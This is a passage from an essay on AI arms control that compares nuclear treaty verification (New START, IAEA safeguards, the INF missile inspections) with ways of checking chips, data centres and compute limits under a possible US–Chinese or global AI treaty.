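The biggest weakness is in the first preparation. Checking what a chip computes without seeing the computation is the same problem that information barriers were meant to solve for warheads, and no nuclear treaty has depended on solving it. New START's inspectors counted objects under soft covers without having to look inside a warhead. Baker concedes that nuclear arms control offers no obvious parallel for checking how someone uses information technology. The precedents therefore strongly support counting and locating chips, where inspectors can adapt methods that have worked. Baker also shows that states have tolerated inspectors near secrets, but does not show that anyone has built equipment that can check what chips do without revealing the computation.

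Several later works question the comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review that contrasts Baker's view with the sceptics', adds that trained weights can spread once released, which could undermine controls on chips. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, while no accepted method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious objection to a treaty about what models can do, but it matters less for a limit on the amount of computation, which can be stated as a number.

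The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten the host's security. This tradeoff is worst for a technology that has many civilian uses and looks the same in civilian and military use, so *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which draws on their work, considers arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed.

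Good equipment could ease that tradeoff, since a monitor that released only a verdict would come close to the ideal inspection that Coe and Vaynman describe. Rules could also help by making differences easier to see. The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles differed by 20 centimetres inside a closed canister, but a treaty could create a visible difference between data centres by allowing fast cables only at sites licensed for training. Thirty years of work on warhead detectors suggests that the equipment will be harder to get right than the rules.

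Politics may limit the depth of inspection before technology does. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements out of 100. They gave START the highest score, 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention 19, although biological weapons are also dangerous. They attribute the highest scores mainly to political symmetry between the parties, and expect deep access to AI systems to be harder to achieve and justify. The scores depend on weights they chose, but the gap is wide and suggests that a US–Chinese agreement could have stronger inspections than a global one.

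Mandatory inventories of data-centre hardware need a central body with the power to demand and receive them. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI versions and gives these inventories a low feasibility rating for now because no such body exists. It rates a public database of news, patents and chip shipments as much more feasible because researchers could start one without anyone's permission.

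Past agreements support Baker's advice to begin with an incomplete system. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker also found that the IAEA could adopt some new inspection technology by majority vote, while wider inspection rights needed ratification by national legislatures and took years longer. An AI treaty should therefore leave the choice of equipment to a technical body with members from both sides. If the treaty named a particular network tap, the parties might have to ratify an amendment for every new generation of chips.
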